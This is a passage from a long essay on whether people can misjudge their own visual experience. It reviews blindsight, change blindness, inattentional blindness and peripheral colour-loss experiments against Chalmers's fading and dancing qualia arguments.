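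Their main evidence is a 2011 experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues. The experimenters weakened the display on G.Y.'s good side until he performed equally well on both sides. He then reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. General caution would have affected both sides alike, so it doesn't explain the difference. He was also equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides, which suggests that he knew he was doing well. But his high bets were less closely tied to correct answers on the blind side.

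Phillips answers that equal scores do not imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can use a traffic light's position to tell that it means stop, while a driver who can't recognise shapes can use its colour. They do equally well but see different things, and they might use different standards for saying that they saw the light clearly. Michel and Lau reply that awareness also varies within G.Y.'s blind half-field, for example when the same stimulus appears in a different place, and they doubt that anyone would change standards so readily. They add that if G.Y. just had unfamiliar experiences, he should have learned to monitor them better after many years of practice.

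Researchers also dispute whether G.Y. is more sensitive in forced choices than in yes-or-no tests. For ordinary vision, a standard correction usually makes the two measurements agree. It worked for G.Y. with moving stimuli, but with stationary gratings he remained more sensitive in the forced choices. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two monkeys with brain damage on one side. Some researchers conclude that the brain can use some information for guessing but not for conscious detection.

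Azzopardi and Cowey later offered a simpler explanation, that G.Y.'s criterion varies from trial to trial. A criterion that varies between 1.5 and 3 makes yes-or-no answers less consistent, so the person looks less sensitive, but it does not affect forced choices. Phillips thinks the criterion varies because G.Y. seldom uses this part of his vision and has little experience to keep it stable. Michel and Lau suggest that it varies because G.Y. has no conscious experience of the gratings to base it on. Both explanations are plausible, and the data do not favour either.

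Phillips's underlying disagreement with Michel and Lau is about what a criterion means. Phillips assumes that the measured criterion, c, describes how a person answers. Michel and Lau think there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level of activity below which the brain produces no experience. For example, neurons that respond to elephants may fire now and then while someone reads a book, but the reader does not have faint experiences of elephants. Michel and Lau also cite illusions in which a sound changes both what people see and the measured c. If c can sometimes reflect what a person experiences, a high c for G.Y. could mean either that he is unconscious of the stimulus or that he is reluctant to report it.

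### The dispute since 2021

*The nature of blindsight*, a 2022 review, still presents unconscious vision and degraded conscious vision as rival models. It includes a test in which G.Y. had to give the opposite of the correct answer. In Persaud and Cowey's 2008 version, he had to name the place where a grating did not appear. On his good side, he improved as the contrast rose. On his blind side, with high contrast, he wrongly named the grating's actual position 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as he named it when that was the right answer. He seems to have had information that he could not control because he was not conscious of it. Phillips replies that G.Y. may have been naming the place with the stronger impression unless he was sure he saw something there, which he rarely was.

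In January 2026 the argument turned to what blindsight could prove even if Michel and Lau are right about G.Y. Researchers who want to isolate experience often compare conditions in which people perform equally well, as Persaud and colleagues did. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Eric Schwitzgebel likens this matching of performance to studying how height affects basketball while holding the players' bone length fixed. Longer bones are most of what makes people taller, and a strong sensory signal may similarly be part of what an experience is. Michel and Lau answer that signal strength and consciousness cannot be the same thing, because they vary separately in blindsight. Schwitzgebel points out that holding bone length fixed would be a mistake even though height and bone length also vary separately to a small degree. People are a centimetre or two taller in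 the morning, when the tissue between their bones is less compressed.

A real gap between experience and performance in G.Y. would not show that the two are separate in general. More trials with G.Y. are unlikely to end the dispute, because the two sides would draw different conclusions from the same results.

### The superblindsighter

In 1995 Ned Block used blindsight to separate two senses of the word "conscious". Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A mental state is access conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning, speech and the control of action. The two normally go together. To show that they might occur separately, Block imagined a "superblindsighter", a blindsight patient who has learned to prompt his own guesses without an experimenter. The knowledge that there is an X on his blind side comes to him the way the solution to a problem can suddenly occur to someone,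 and he can talk about it and act on it. But he says that nothing on that side looks like anything to him.

Block did not claim that anyone like this exists, and real patients are far less capable. G.Y.'s sensitivity to contrast on his blind side is about a hundredth of normal. Patients seldom use their blind vision spontaneously. The psychologist Anthony Marcel said that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water on the blind side, although Phillips calls the example fanciful, since these patients could not recognise a glass there.

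There are some signs of more flexible use. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, mentions that an arrow on G.Y.'s blind side could direct his attention to where a dot was about to appear, and that he learned to adjust when the experimenters made the arrow misleading. He can also choose among four options instead of two. T.N., a patient blind on both sides, walked down a corridor and avoided the obstacles. But neither patient knows what is in front of him nearly as easily as the superblindsighter does.

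The superblindsighter is closer to Joe than any real patient is, because he has much of the function of sight without the experience. But he correctly judges that the experience is missing, so he does not count against the noticing premise. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that the superblindsighter would be missing anything except information. Dennett suggested that if such a patient complained that his vision lacked its usual feel, he might be noticing how little information it gave him and misdescribing that. If the information became as rich as in ordinary sight and the complaints stopped, Dennett would say that the patient could now see. Someone who thinks that Joe is possible could say that the patient had become like Joe.

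### A man who denied his remaining sight

In 1991, Hartmann and colleagues described a patient who thought he was blind but could read words and recognise faces. He was closer to being a superblindsighter than G.Y. is. Block calls the condition "Reverse Anton's Syndrome" and notes that the man had no obvious reason to lie or deceive himself.

The man's surviving patch of visual cortex explains how he recognised the words, but not why he denied seeing them. He also had damage to both parietal lobes, which help to control attention. Block cites David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's theory that visual experience requires both attention and activity in the ventral stream, the pathway through the lower part of the brain that serves recognition. If the damage prevented attention from reaching that pathway, the man may have known the words without experiencing them. His inability to tell whether a room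 was lit fits this explanation, since someone with visual experience in even a small part of the visual field ought to notice when the lights go out.

Alternatively, he may have seen the words without realising it. This would be the opposite of Joe's mistake, but also a serious one, because the man denied having any sight even when he had just read a word. Chalmers could point to the parietal damage, but he would need evidence that the man reasoned badly about other things.

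### How the patients compare with Joe

Whether blindsight patients have lost visual experience depends on the patient and the stimulus. One patient, G.Y., probably has some experience of fast, high-contrast movement on his blind side, though it is much less rich than ordinary sight. Nobody knows whether faint or stationary patterns produce any experience.

The patients say that they do not see, even when an experimenter asks them to attend to a particular flash. If Michel and Lau are right, these denials are often correct. If Phillips is right, many of them are mistaken, or at least misleading, but the experiences are so faint that the error could be consistent with the noticing premise. Either way, none of the patients makes Joe's mistake of judging that they have a rich experience which has in fact faded.

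Their reasoning seems sound. G.Y. has followed complicated instructions through many long experiments and understands his condition well. Michel and Lau mention that he has a small lesion in the right parietal lobe, whose importance is unclear, but he has never confabulated as H.S. did.

People with blindsight have badly damaged visual abilities. G.Y. can often say which way a spot is moving on his blind side, but in everyday life he relies almost entirely on his good side. When answering an experimenter's questions, he can do things on his blind side that he would never attempt at home. Joe remarks on the bright red uniforms without prompting.

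## Change blindness and slow change

When a patient is badly wrong about what they see, Chalmers can point to the brain damage. He cannot do that with change blindness, the failure to notice a large change in a scene, because it is common in healthy people with good eyesight. *Change Blindness* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005) describes an experiment in which half of the viewers did not notice two people in a photograph exchanging heads while the viewers were moving their eyes. Results like this seem to show that a rational person can overlook a big change in their own experience, though this requires that the viewers' experience really changed. The results trouble Chalmers only if the viewers were also attending to that experience at the time.

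### The flicker method

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, showed people two alternating versions of a photograph, separated by a blank grey screen. Each picture lasted 240 milliseconds and each blank 80. Between the two versions, an object appeared or vanished, changed colour or moved. The viewers knew what kinds of change to expect. They pressed a key when they saw one and then had to describe it, which ruled out lucky guesses.

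Viewers took an average of 4.7 seconds to find a change to something people mention when they describe the scene, such as a helicopter that shifted position. They took an average of 10.9 seconds to find a change to something nobody mentioned, such as a railing behind some people, although these changes covered a larger area. In a few pictures, some viewers still hadn't found the change after 50 seconds. When the researchers removed the blanks, the average fell to 0.9 seconds.

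A sudden change normally produces a flash of movement at one place, which draws the eye there. The blanks make the whole picture flicker, so nothing marks the place of the change, and the viewer has to search the scene item by item.

Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. Showing each picture for 560 milliseconds without interruption hardly helped, so the problem was not a lack of time to store the picture in memory. Viewers found the change much faster if a word or two beforehand named the thing that would change, so the flicker had not made the objects too hard to see. Naming the wrong thing did not help.

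Rensink and colleagues concluded that people see something change only while attending to it, and that whatever they are not attending to is replaced in visual memory by what comes next. However, George and Flombaum (2026), in *Attention in crisis*, report three experiments and simulations that account for the difficulty of the flicker task without any limit on attention, using a model of how the visual system pools the signals it receives. If they are right, pooling may have lost some of the missed detail regardless of where the viewer was attending.

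### Changes too slow to notice

Every earlier demonstration of change blindness had hidden the moment of change behind a disruption such as a blank, a blink or an eye movement. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, used no disruption. They made 12-second films in which one photograph dissolved into another, so that a chimney, for example, gradually faded from a roof. Viewers knew that something was changing and tried to find it. At the end they clicked where they thought the change had happened.

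Viewers of the slow films clicked on the right place for 64 per cent of the objects that faded in or out. Other people saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, then a blank for a quarter of a second, then the second picture. They found 57 per cent of these changes, which is not reliably different. Colour changes were harder to find in the slow films (31 per cent) than across the blank (41 per cent). These figures include some lucky guesses, because people who saw only one picture and guessed what might change were right 16 per cent of the time for objects and 20 per cent for colours. When one picture instantly replaced the other with no blank, viewers found 97 per cent of the object changes and 92 per cent of the colour changes.

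Viewers who happened to be attending to the right part of the picture could see the slow changes happen. Simons and colleagues suspect that people trusted any visible change to catch their attention, and so did not try to memorise the scene. One participant in a pilot study realised that this was not working, and began studying the picture at the start and then closing their eyes until the film ended.

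People also miss changes during face-to-face conversations. In *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, Simons and Levin (1998) describe an experiment in which an experimenter began talking to a pedestrian. Two people carrying a door then walked between them, and a different experimenter took the first one's place behind the door. About half of the pedestrians carried on talking without noticing that they were speaking to someone else.

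### Confidence about noticing

Most people expect to do much better than this. In a study by Levin and colleagues (2000), described in Beck, Levin and Angelone's *Change blindness blindness* (2007), people predicted that they would detect certain changes 83 per cent of the time, but only 11 per cent of the participants in the original experiments had noticed them. In a later study, some people said the changes would "just pop out", and fewer than 15 per cent mentioned memory when explaining their predictions.

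Beck and colleagues studied what people fail to consider when they predict whether changes will be noticed. In their main experiment, one object in a picture turned into another during a brief blank. Some participants looked for changes, while others searched the picture for a pair of glasses and did not expect any changes. The second group missed more changes, especially in cluttered scenes. Participants who only made predictions expected the two tasks to be equally easy, however many objects the scene contained.

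This overconfidence is a mistake about the ability to notice changes. Someone who wrongly predicts that they would notice a vanishing chimney may still be right about how a roof looks to them. They might make the prediction because they believe they experience the whole scene in detail at every moment, but none of these participants had to say whether they believed that.

### Missing something unexpected

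Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. Unlike change blindness, it does not require a change or a comparison with an earlier scene. In the best-known experiment, people counted the passes between basketball players in white shirts while a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds. About half of them did not report seeing her.

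Many psychologists have concluded that people have no experience of what they miss in this way. Nartker, Firestone, Ian Phillips and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, which reports five experiments with over 25,000 people in total. They argue that a person can see something faintly and still be too cautious to report it, and Phillips makes the same argument about G.Y.

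In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side, and 107 of the 374 participants (29 per cent) said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters told them about the line and asked whether it had been on the left or the right. Of those 107 people, 64 per cent chose correctly, compared with the 50 per cent or so expected from guessing. In a later experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often some white squares bounced off the edges. As a group, people who denied seeing the shape did slightly better than chance at naming its colour and form, but they could not say which side it had been on.

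The experimenters also asked people who had been shown nothing extra whether they had noticed anything. They compared these answers with those of people who had been shown something, and found that participants generally leaned towards saying "no". Someone who is unsure what they saw, or who worries about seeming not to have done the task, has good reason to answer that way.

One of the paper's peer reviewers thought the conclusion should be modest. In the first experiment 39 of the 107 chose the wrong side, so about 39 others probably guessed the right side by luck. That leaves about 29 people who had taken something in. Counting them as having noticed would lower the rate of inattentional blindness only from 29 to 21 per cent. Nartker and colleagues reply that this treats awareness as all or nothing. They think it comes in degrees, so many of the 107 may have seen the line a little.

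Another reviewer asked whether people might have used information about the line without being conscious of it. The experiments do not rule this out, just as G.Y.'s correct guesses do not settle whether he had any experience. Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, offers some evidence that people do lack the experience. His participants tracked moving items while a small cue, such as an arrow, briefly appeared among the items on half of 300 trials. They had good reason to expect the cue, but they still missed it when their attention was elsewhere. Cues that people reported missing also affected them differently from cues they reported seeing. If people had seen all the cues normally and then forgotten some, the forgotten ones should have had the same effects as the others. Rensink concludes that the failure is mostly one of perception.

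If Rensink is right, people who say they did not see the gorilla are usually right about their experience. Nartker and colleagues' view implies that many of them had a faint experience of it and denied it. Those people would be underreporting their experience, whereas Joe claims much more experience than he has.

### What viewers experience when they miss a change

Change blindness is harder to interpret. Suppose someone looks at a pile of 30 coins, then at the same pile with one coin added, and notices no difference. They may still have seen every coin, including the extra one. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued along these lines that people can see two things that differ, and see the part that makes them differ, without noticing the difference. On this view, a viewer may fully experience an aeroplane with an engine, and then the same aeroplane without it, but never compare the two.

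Simons and Ambinder make a similar point about what the brain stores. To detect a change, the visual system has to retain something of the old scene and compare it with the new one. A failure of comparison would be enough to cause change blindness, even if the stored picture were perfect. In some experiments people who had missed a change could later recognise both the old object and the new one more often than chance. So missing a change does not imply that the viewer failed to take in the scene. (It does not follow that they experienced the objects they later recognised, since the brain may store more than a person experiences.)

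Daniel Dennett and others hold that unattended detail was never part of experience. Rensink and colleagues cite him for the idea that the brain gains little from representing everything at once if attention can move quickly to whatever matters. On this view, the scene seems richly detailed because people find detail wherever they look. If this is true, the missing engine hardly affects the experience of someone attending to the people on the tarmac, so there is very little change in experience for them to overlook.

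If Dretske's description fits, the viewer's experience changed a good deal and the viewer missed it. If Dennett is right, the experience barely changed, but viewers who believe they experience the whole scene in detail are wrong about how rich their experience is. Rensink and colleagues say that observers do feel this way. But their experiments measured how quickly people found changes, and a slow search doesn't show how much detail the searcher experienced or thought they experienced.

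On either view, the person in the flicker experiment is not much like Joe, because they know that something in the picture is changing and that they have not found it. They would resemble Joe only if they confidently said that nothing was changing.

### Chalmers's switch

The argument about Joe, if it works, shows that a silicon isomorph would have some experience, but not that its experience would be the same as the original person's. The isomorph might see blue where the original sees red, and the half-replaced people in between might see various purples, as vividly as anyone sees red, without being badly wrong about anything. So Chalmers uses a different thought experiment, for which he needs a principle about noticing change.

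1. He supposes that his silicon isomorph sees blue where he sees red, and considers the people in between with 10 per cent of the brain replaced, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable steps could not lead all the way from red to blue, so two neighbours in the row must have noticeably different experiences.
2. These neighbours differ physically only in one circuit, at most a tenth of the system, which is made of neurons in one of them and silicon in the other. For simplicity, Chalmers imagines that one sees red and the other sees blue.
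3. A surgeon builds the silicon circuit into the head of the one who sees red, as a backup, and adds a switch that controls which circuit acts on the rest of the brain.
4. When someone flips the switch, this person becomes physically like the neighbour who sees blue, apart from an idle circuit. An apple on the desk that looked red now looks blue. Flipping the switch back makes it look red again.

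As with Joe, the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person does not start, or exclaim, or think that something odd has happened, even while staring at the apple as the colours "dance" back and forth. Chalmers finds this absurd. He holds that when a person's experience changes significantly, the person can notice the change as long as they are rational and paying attention. (He limits the circuit to about a tenth of the brain because flipping a much larger one might create a new person, who could hardly be expected to notice a difference from someone else's experience.)

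He once preferred this argument to the one about Joe because the change is sudden and takes place in full view. He also thought that people rely on the principle without realising it. The molecules in a neuron change constantly while the neuron keeps doing the same job. He writes that our own colours might be dancing all the time if experience could change without anyone being able to notice.

Chalmers admits some loopholes in his argument. Two dark reds may be so alike that nobody could tell them apart, so a switch between them would go unnoticed. The most relevant loophole here is that colours at the edges of what someone sees might change without their noticing if they are not attending to them. A critic could then say that experience depends on what the brain is made of only where the person is not attending. Chalmers finds this very unsatisfying, since a green patch at the edge would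 presumably have to turn red again as soon as the person attended to it.

The experiments on slow change help explain why Chalmers uses a switch. If surgeons replaced a man's neurons over several years and his reds drifted towards blue, his failure to notice would not be very surprising, since people miss a chimney that vanishes over 12 seconds and can lose much of their sight to glaucoma without realising it. With a switch, gradual change could not explain a failure to notice, and the man would need little memory to compare the red and blue experiences, because they follow one another immediately and as often as the surgeon likes.

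### Schwitzgebel's objection

In 2010 Schwitzgebel used change blindness to challenge the idea that such a failure to notice would be absurd. If experience is fairly rich, people with change blindness fail to notice substantial changes in it. He granted that their failures are probably less severe than the one Chalmers describes, and that in many cases the viewer is not attending to what changes. But the pedestrians in the door experiment were talking to the man who was replaced, so it is not obvious that inattention explains their mistake. Schwitzgebel concluded only that such cases should make us less sure that nobody could miss a radical change in experience, especially in strange circumstances.

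The pedestrians are his best example, but someone can attend to a man without attending to the shape of his face. Simons and Ambinder suggest that a viewer who attends to an object still has to take in the features that will change, and compare them before and after, to notice the change. A pedestrian thinking about the conversation may do neither. He might also be right about how the second man looks to him, and wrong only in assuming that the first man looked the same.

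People with change blindness can also be helped. In the flicker experiment, a word naming the changing object made the change much easier to find, and people could see the slow changes when they attended to the right place. Nothing would help the person with the switch. If the surgeon told him to watch the apple because it was about to turn blue, he would watch closely and report that it had stayed red. Chalmers says there would be no point in running the experiment, because we already know what the person would report.

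Because of this difference, change blindness does little to undermine Chalmers's principle, which is that an attentive person can notice a significant change. Viewers who find the vanishing engine as soon as someone mentions engines clearly can notice it. They miss it at first because they have not yet made a comparison that their brains are able to make. In the switch, by contrast, the rest of the brain has no difference to detect.

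However, the evidence for the principle has the same gap as the evidence from falling asleep. Whenever people do notice that their experience has changed, their brain signals have changed too.

Schwitzgebel's other objection uses this gap and does not depend on change blindness. He asks us to imagine, as a simplification, that introspection is done by a module near the front of the brain that gets its information from the visual areas at the back. Chalmers's surgeon changes the visual areas in a way that alters experience but leaves the information sent forward the same. The module would then reach the same judgment as before, and it is hard to see why anyone should expect otherwise. He compares the case to a brain in a vat, which receives the same sensory input as a normal brain and so cannot tell that its surroundings are different.

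Chalmers agrees, as he does about Joe, that the person would not notice. But Schwitzgebel has explained why this failure to notice would be unsurprising if experience did depend on something besides the brain's organisation. Chalmers set out to settle whether it does, so the oddness of the failure can give his argument little support.

### Answers to the four questions

Nobody in these experiments has lost their visual experience. A missed change may have altered a person's experience a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether people experience the parts of a scene they are not attending to. Someone who misses a gorilla may have had no experience of it or a faint one.

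The pedestrians who noticed nothing presumably believed that they were still talking to the same man. They formed no view about whether his face looked different until someone asked, and by then they had to rely on memory. Viewers in the flicker and slow-change experiments knew that they had not found the change they were looking for, and they could see it once they attended to the right place. Unlike Joe, none of these people goes on being wrong while attending to the experience in question.

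Students who miss a moving railing are more useful examples than the neurological patients, mainly because they reason as well as anyone. Chalmers therefore cannot describe them as having impaired belief-formation. They do overrate their own ability to notice things, but so do most people.

The viewers' abilities are also normal, though people are normally worse at detecting changes than most suppose. A viewer who missed the chimney fading away cannot point to where it was, whereas Joe would spot it as quickly as he used to.

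## Colour missing from the edge of view

Joe's reds have turned to a tepid pink wherever he looks, whereas someone who misses a vanishing chimney has overlooked one thing in a scene. The closest laboratory match to Joe's case is an experiment by Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), reported in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*. They removed the colour from most of what 160 healthy young adults could see, and many of them noticed nothing.

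### Keeping colour only near the gaze

The participants watched 360-degree films of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal or a street dance, in virtual-reality headsets. They had no task except to look around as they would in real life. Trackers in the headset measured the direction of their gaze 120 times a second, and the software turned the picture grey beyond a certain distance from the point where they were looking. The coloured area moved with their eyes, so they could never look directly at the grey.

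Each person watched five 20-second films, the first four of which were normal. The fifth stayed normal for seven seconds, lost the colour around its edges over the next five, and remained that way for the last eight. Everything within 4 degrees of the centre of gaze kept its full colour. Beyond that, the colours faded until they reached grey at a set boundary. The boundary was 10, 17.5, 25 or 32.5 degrees from the centre, and 40 people saw each version. A degree is about a centimetre at arm's length, so the smallest coloured area was about the size of a side plate held at that distance, and it took up less than 5 per cent of the visual field.

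As soon as the film ended, an experimenter asked four questions. The first was whether the person had noticed anything strange, and the last was "Did you notice anything different about the colors in the last scene?" The experimenter then put the person back into the film, switched the colour at the edges on and off, explained the trick, and asked whether they had noticed it before. Only people who answered no every time counted as unaware. They made up 30 per cent of the group with the smallest coloured area, 50 and 65 per cent of the middle groups, and 83 per cent of the group with the largest.

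The last figure is less impressive than it seems, because the headset's picture extended only about 45 degrees to either side. When people looked straight ahead, only the outermost part of the picture was fully grey. The 30 per cent figure is harder to explain away, because those 12 people had spent eight seconds looking around a scene that was grey nearly everywhere.

Some participants may have seen the grey and not said so. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that people asked whether they noticed anything unusual tend to say no. Cohen's experiment had no group whose fifth film stayed normal, so it could not show how strong that tendency was. But participants were astonished when the experimenter showed them what they had missed, and they would have had less reason to be if they had merely been cautious. Others may have noticed the grey and forgotten it. Cohen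 and colleagues concede that their method cannot rule this out, though they doubt that anyone would forget such a striking loss of colour within seconds.

### Attending to the edges

Every participant could see the grey edges once the experimenter had pointed them out, so their eyes could detect the loss. The outer retina has fewer colour-sensitive cells than the centre, but people see colours at the edge of view nearly as well if the patches are large enough.

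In a second experiment, 20 people who had taken part in the first watched for colour disappearing and pressed a button when they noticed it. The researchers moved the boundary in or out after each film until they found the distance at which a person noticed the loss half the time. That distance averaged about 37.5 degrees, whereas 83 per cent of the people who had no warning had missed a boundary of 32.5 degrees. Attention helped a great deal, but people still pressed the button an average of 4.7 seconds after the colour began to fade, and the fading itself took only four.

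In *Characterizing a snapshot of perceptual experience*, Cohen, Ostrand and colleagues (2021) gave people a single glance at pictures whose outer parts were scrambled. People noticed the scrambling more often when they paid more attention to the edges.

### Subjective inflation

One explanation for these failures is that people overrate what they see at the edge of view, an effect psychologists call subjective inflation. Knotts, Michel and Odegaard (2020), in *Defending subjective inflation*, define it as a difference in subjective ratings between two conditions in which people perform equally well. Typically, people are more willing to say they saw something if it was far from the centre of gaze or if they were not attending to it.

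Solovey, Graney and Lau (2014), in *A decisional account of subjective inflation of visual perception at the periphery*, tested four people on about 2,000 trials each. On every trial, one patch of visual noise appeared at the centre of gaze and another 12 degrees away. Each patch had an even chance of containing faint stripes, and an arrow then told the participant which one to report on. The researchers adjusted the stripes until people were equally sensitive in both places. Participants still reported seeing stripes more often in the outer patch, whether or not there were any.

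The participants' response criterion averaged about 0.64 in the centre, which is cautious, and about −0.16 at the edge, which is slightly lax. A person with these criteria and a sensitivity (d′) of 2, the middle of the range the researchers aimed for, would report 64 per cent of the stripes in the centre and 88 per cent of those at the edge. They would also report stripes on 5 per cent of the central trials that had none, and on 20 per cent of such trials at the edge.

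Solovey and colleagues explain this by supposing that signals from the edge of view vary more from trial to trial, and that people apply one standard to the whole visual field. As a result, random fluctuations pass the standard more often at the edge. When the researchers enlarged the stripes at the edge to make up for the coarser vision there, the bias became similar at the edge and the centre.

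It is less clear what the bias shows about experience. In *Inflation versus filling-in*, Odegaard, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe inflation as incorrect introspection, in which people mistake weak or absent experience at the edge of view for rich experience. That almost describes Joe. However, *An embarrassment of richnesses* (2024) points out that a person who wrongly reports stripes may be having an illusory experience of stripes, in which case they would be wrong about the screen but right about their experience.

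In *Deflating inflation*, Abid (2019) argues that if the shift in criterion happens within perception, inflation is just another name for filling-in, and if it happens afterwards, when the person decides what to say, it has no bearing on experience. Knotts and colleagues reply that inflation and filling-in are at least distinct in theory, since either could occur without the other. That leaves open which of them is happening in a given experiment, the same difficulty as with G.Y.'s high criterion.

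The case for inflation as overrating has also weakened. At a 2025 conference, Odegaard's group reported a retest on a wide screen, summarised in the Vision Sciences Society's *Decision Making* (2025). People still reported too many things in places they were not attending to, even after the experimenters told them about this bias. But when the researchers matched performance at different distances from the centre of view, confidence fell towards the edge. Toscani and colleagues (2021), in *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, had found similar underconfidence in judgments about tilt. However, people trust the edge of view more than the centre when telling a beach from a forest, a task the edge does well. On the whole, people seem to know roughly which tasks the edge of their vision is good for.

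### Colour supplied by the brain

The rival explanation is that the brain supplied the missing colour, so the edge of the scene still looked coloured. The brain may do this by combining successive glances into an experience of colour everywhere, a suggestion that Discover magazine reports from work by Cohen and Rubenstein. In *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) review the evidence that the brain enriches the edge of view and argue that overrating cannot be the whole explanation.

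In the uniformity illusion, someone stares at the middle of a pattern whose edges differ from its centre, and after several seconds the edges often seem to change to match. In 2026 Otten and colleagues waited until people reported this, then changed the centre to match the real edges. Many people still saw the edges in the illusory colour or size, which a mere belief about the edges would be unlikely to cause. But an older experiment with tilted patterns found that the after-effects followed the real tilt of the lines at the edge, so this kind of filling-in may leave the early stages of vision unchanged.

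Knowing an object's usual colour can also change the colour people see. When people adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey, they tend to make it slightly blue, which suggests that a truly grey banana looks a little yellow to them. Metzger and colleagues found a stronger effect of this kind when the objects were 10 degrees from the centre of gaze. Beatson and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs with the colour removed towards the edges, and it learned to restore plausible colours. A brain could in principle do the same, because the colours of things like grass and sky are predictable.

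These effects fall far short of colouring an entire street. The uniformity illusion usually takes seconds of steady staring, while people looking around a scene move their eyes three or four times a second. Nautilus' *We're Not So Blind to Detail After All* (2023) describes an experiment in which Cohen's group made some people familiar with a scene before altering its edges, sometimes by turning them black and white. People who knew the scene noticed the change more often than those who didn't, which is direct evidence against filling-in from memory. If memory supplied the missing colour, they should have missed the change more often.

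*Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in virtual reality. Two of the six people who had just glimpsed a neighbouring part of a scene they had studied noticed that the edges of the next view were grey. None of the six who had just seen a blank grey picture noticed. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. If the effect is real, it fits the idea that people discover a loss by comparing what they see with what they expected, since a person who expects a red awning is better placed to notice that the red is missing.

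Filling-in is different from ordinary colour vision, and people may well be right that the edge of their view normally looks coloured. In *What is visible across the visual field?*, Haun (2021) used a model of human sight to estimate how much colour survives towards the edges of natural scenes, and found no large difference in kind between edge and centre. Cohen's participants are a special case because the headset had removed the colour.

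### Three interpretations

The 12 people who missed nearly all the grey might have been in any of three conditions.

1. The edges of their experience had turned pale, and they believed that those edges were still colourful.
2. Their experience was still coloured all over, because the brain was supplying the colour. They were wrong only about the film.
3. They had formed no judgment about the edges, so they had nothing to be wrong about.

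Only the first would be a mistake like Joe's. The third seems likeliest for most of them. Nobody asked them during the film whether the edges looked coloured, and their answers afterwards were about what they had noticed. People can report noticing nothing different about the colours without claiming that everything looked colourful.

The simplest test for the third would be to ask people while the edges were still grey. Experimenters could freeze the film in the headset and ask, "Does the scene look coloured all the way to the edge?", then tell the person to attend to the edge without moving their eyes and ask again. Someone who said yes and then no would have based the first answer on a general assumption, as the man who saw only grey might have done if a nurse had asked him about his spinach. Someone who said yes both times would be either filling in the colour or making Joe's mistake.

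It is harder to tell whether someone's brain fills in the missing colour or they only believe they see it. The person could adjust a coloured patch until it matched the edge of their view. A pale match from someone who claimed to see vivid colour would suggest a wrong belief. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026) uses a similar method, asking people to reproduce faint stripes as well as say whether they saw them, to separate changes in experience from changes in how people decide. In the colour test, though, someone could match a tree with green because they know that trees are green. Cohen and colleagues describe this as the main obstacle to testing for filling-in.

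After-effects would help show whether people see the missing colour or only believe they do. Staring at red makes a white wall look greenish afterwards, but merely knowing that something is red does not. If people had such after-effects from colours that were never shown at the edge of the display, the brain must have been producing a colour signal. Finding no after-effects would be less conclusive, given the result with tilted patterns.

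### How close the viewers come to Joe

The colour had gone from the display, but whether it had also gone from the viewers' experience is disputed. If it had, their experience faded much as Joe's did, except that the shirt they were looking at stayed bright red.

The viewers who missed the loss were sincere, as their surprise suggests. But those who were asked to attend to the edges saw that they were grey, whereas Joe never sees that his shirt is pink. The exception is the second experiment, where attentive viewers still missed the loss about half the time when the boundary was around 37.5 degrees, even though they were looking for it. However, they had to watch the whole scene at once, and the colour was completely gone for only a second, from the part of the picture where colour is hardest to see. Chalmers already allows for mistakes at the edges of vision, and a defender of the noticing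 premise could fairly easily count this as one of them.

Nothing suggests that the participants' reasoning was impaired. The researchers recruited people without neurological or psychiatric conditions, and most of them failed to notice the missing colour only because they had no reason to check.

The viewers' abilities had changed in one respect, since they could not have used the colour of a coat at the edge of the film to find a friend in the crowd. *Color needs luminance for visual selection during scene search* (2026) describes earlier studies in which losing colour there affected how long people took to find things and where they moved their eyes. The viewers' brains were also receiving different signals from before, which is why they could see the grey once they attended to it, whereas Joe's remaining neurons receive the same signals they always did.

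## Ordinary errors about one's own experience

The viewers who missed the grey edges could see them once someone told them to look. The noticing premise would be harder to defend if healthy people attended to their own experience for years and still described it wrongly. Philosophers who distrust introspection think this has happened with some blind people who can walk up to a wall and stop just short of it.

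In 1749 the French philosopher Denis Diderot described a blind acquaintance who could detect objects in front of him and judge their distance. Diderot thought he did this by feeling the air on his face. Many blind people with the same ability also felt that it came from their faces, and researchers came to call it facial vision. One later review listed 14 theories of how it worked, some involving electricity or magnetism.

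### The Cornell experiments

In 1944, Michael Supa, Milton Cotzin and Karl Dallenbach of Cornell University reported experiments to find out which sense blind people use to detect obstacles (reprinted in the American Foundation for the Blind's *Research Bulletin*, 1966). They blindfolded two blind students, one of them Supa, and two sighted graduate students. Each person walked towards a wall or a hardboard screen and raised their right arm when they first noticed it. They then went as close as they could without touching it and raised their left arm.

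The blind students disagreed about how they detected the wall. Supa thought he heard it. Edward Smallwood, who could detect it from much further away than anyone else, was certain that sounds only distracted him. He said the wall "casts a shadow on my forehead which is felt", and that the shadow grew more intense as he approached. The sighted students walked into the wall at first but began to succeed within ten trials.

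The experimenters then changed what reached the walkers' ears and skin.

1. They replaced shoes on a wooden floor with socks on a double layer of carpet. The average distance at which Smallwood noticed the screen fell from about 5 metres to 2.5.
2. They covered the walkers' heads with a heavy felt veil and their hands with gauntlets, which kept out moving air but let sound through. All four could still find the screen.
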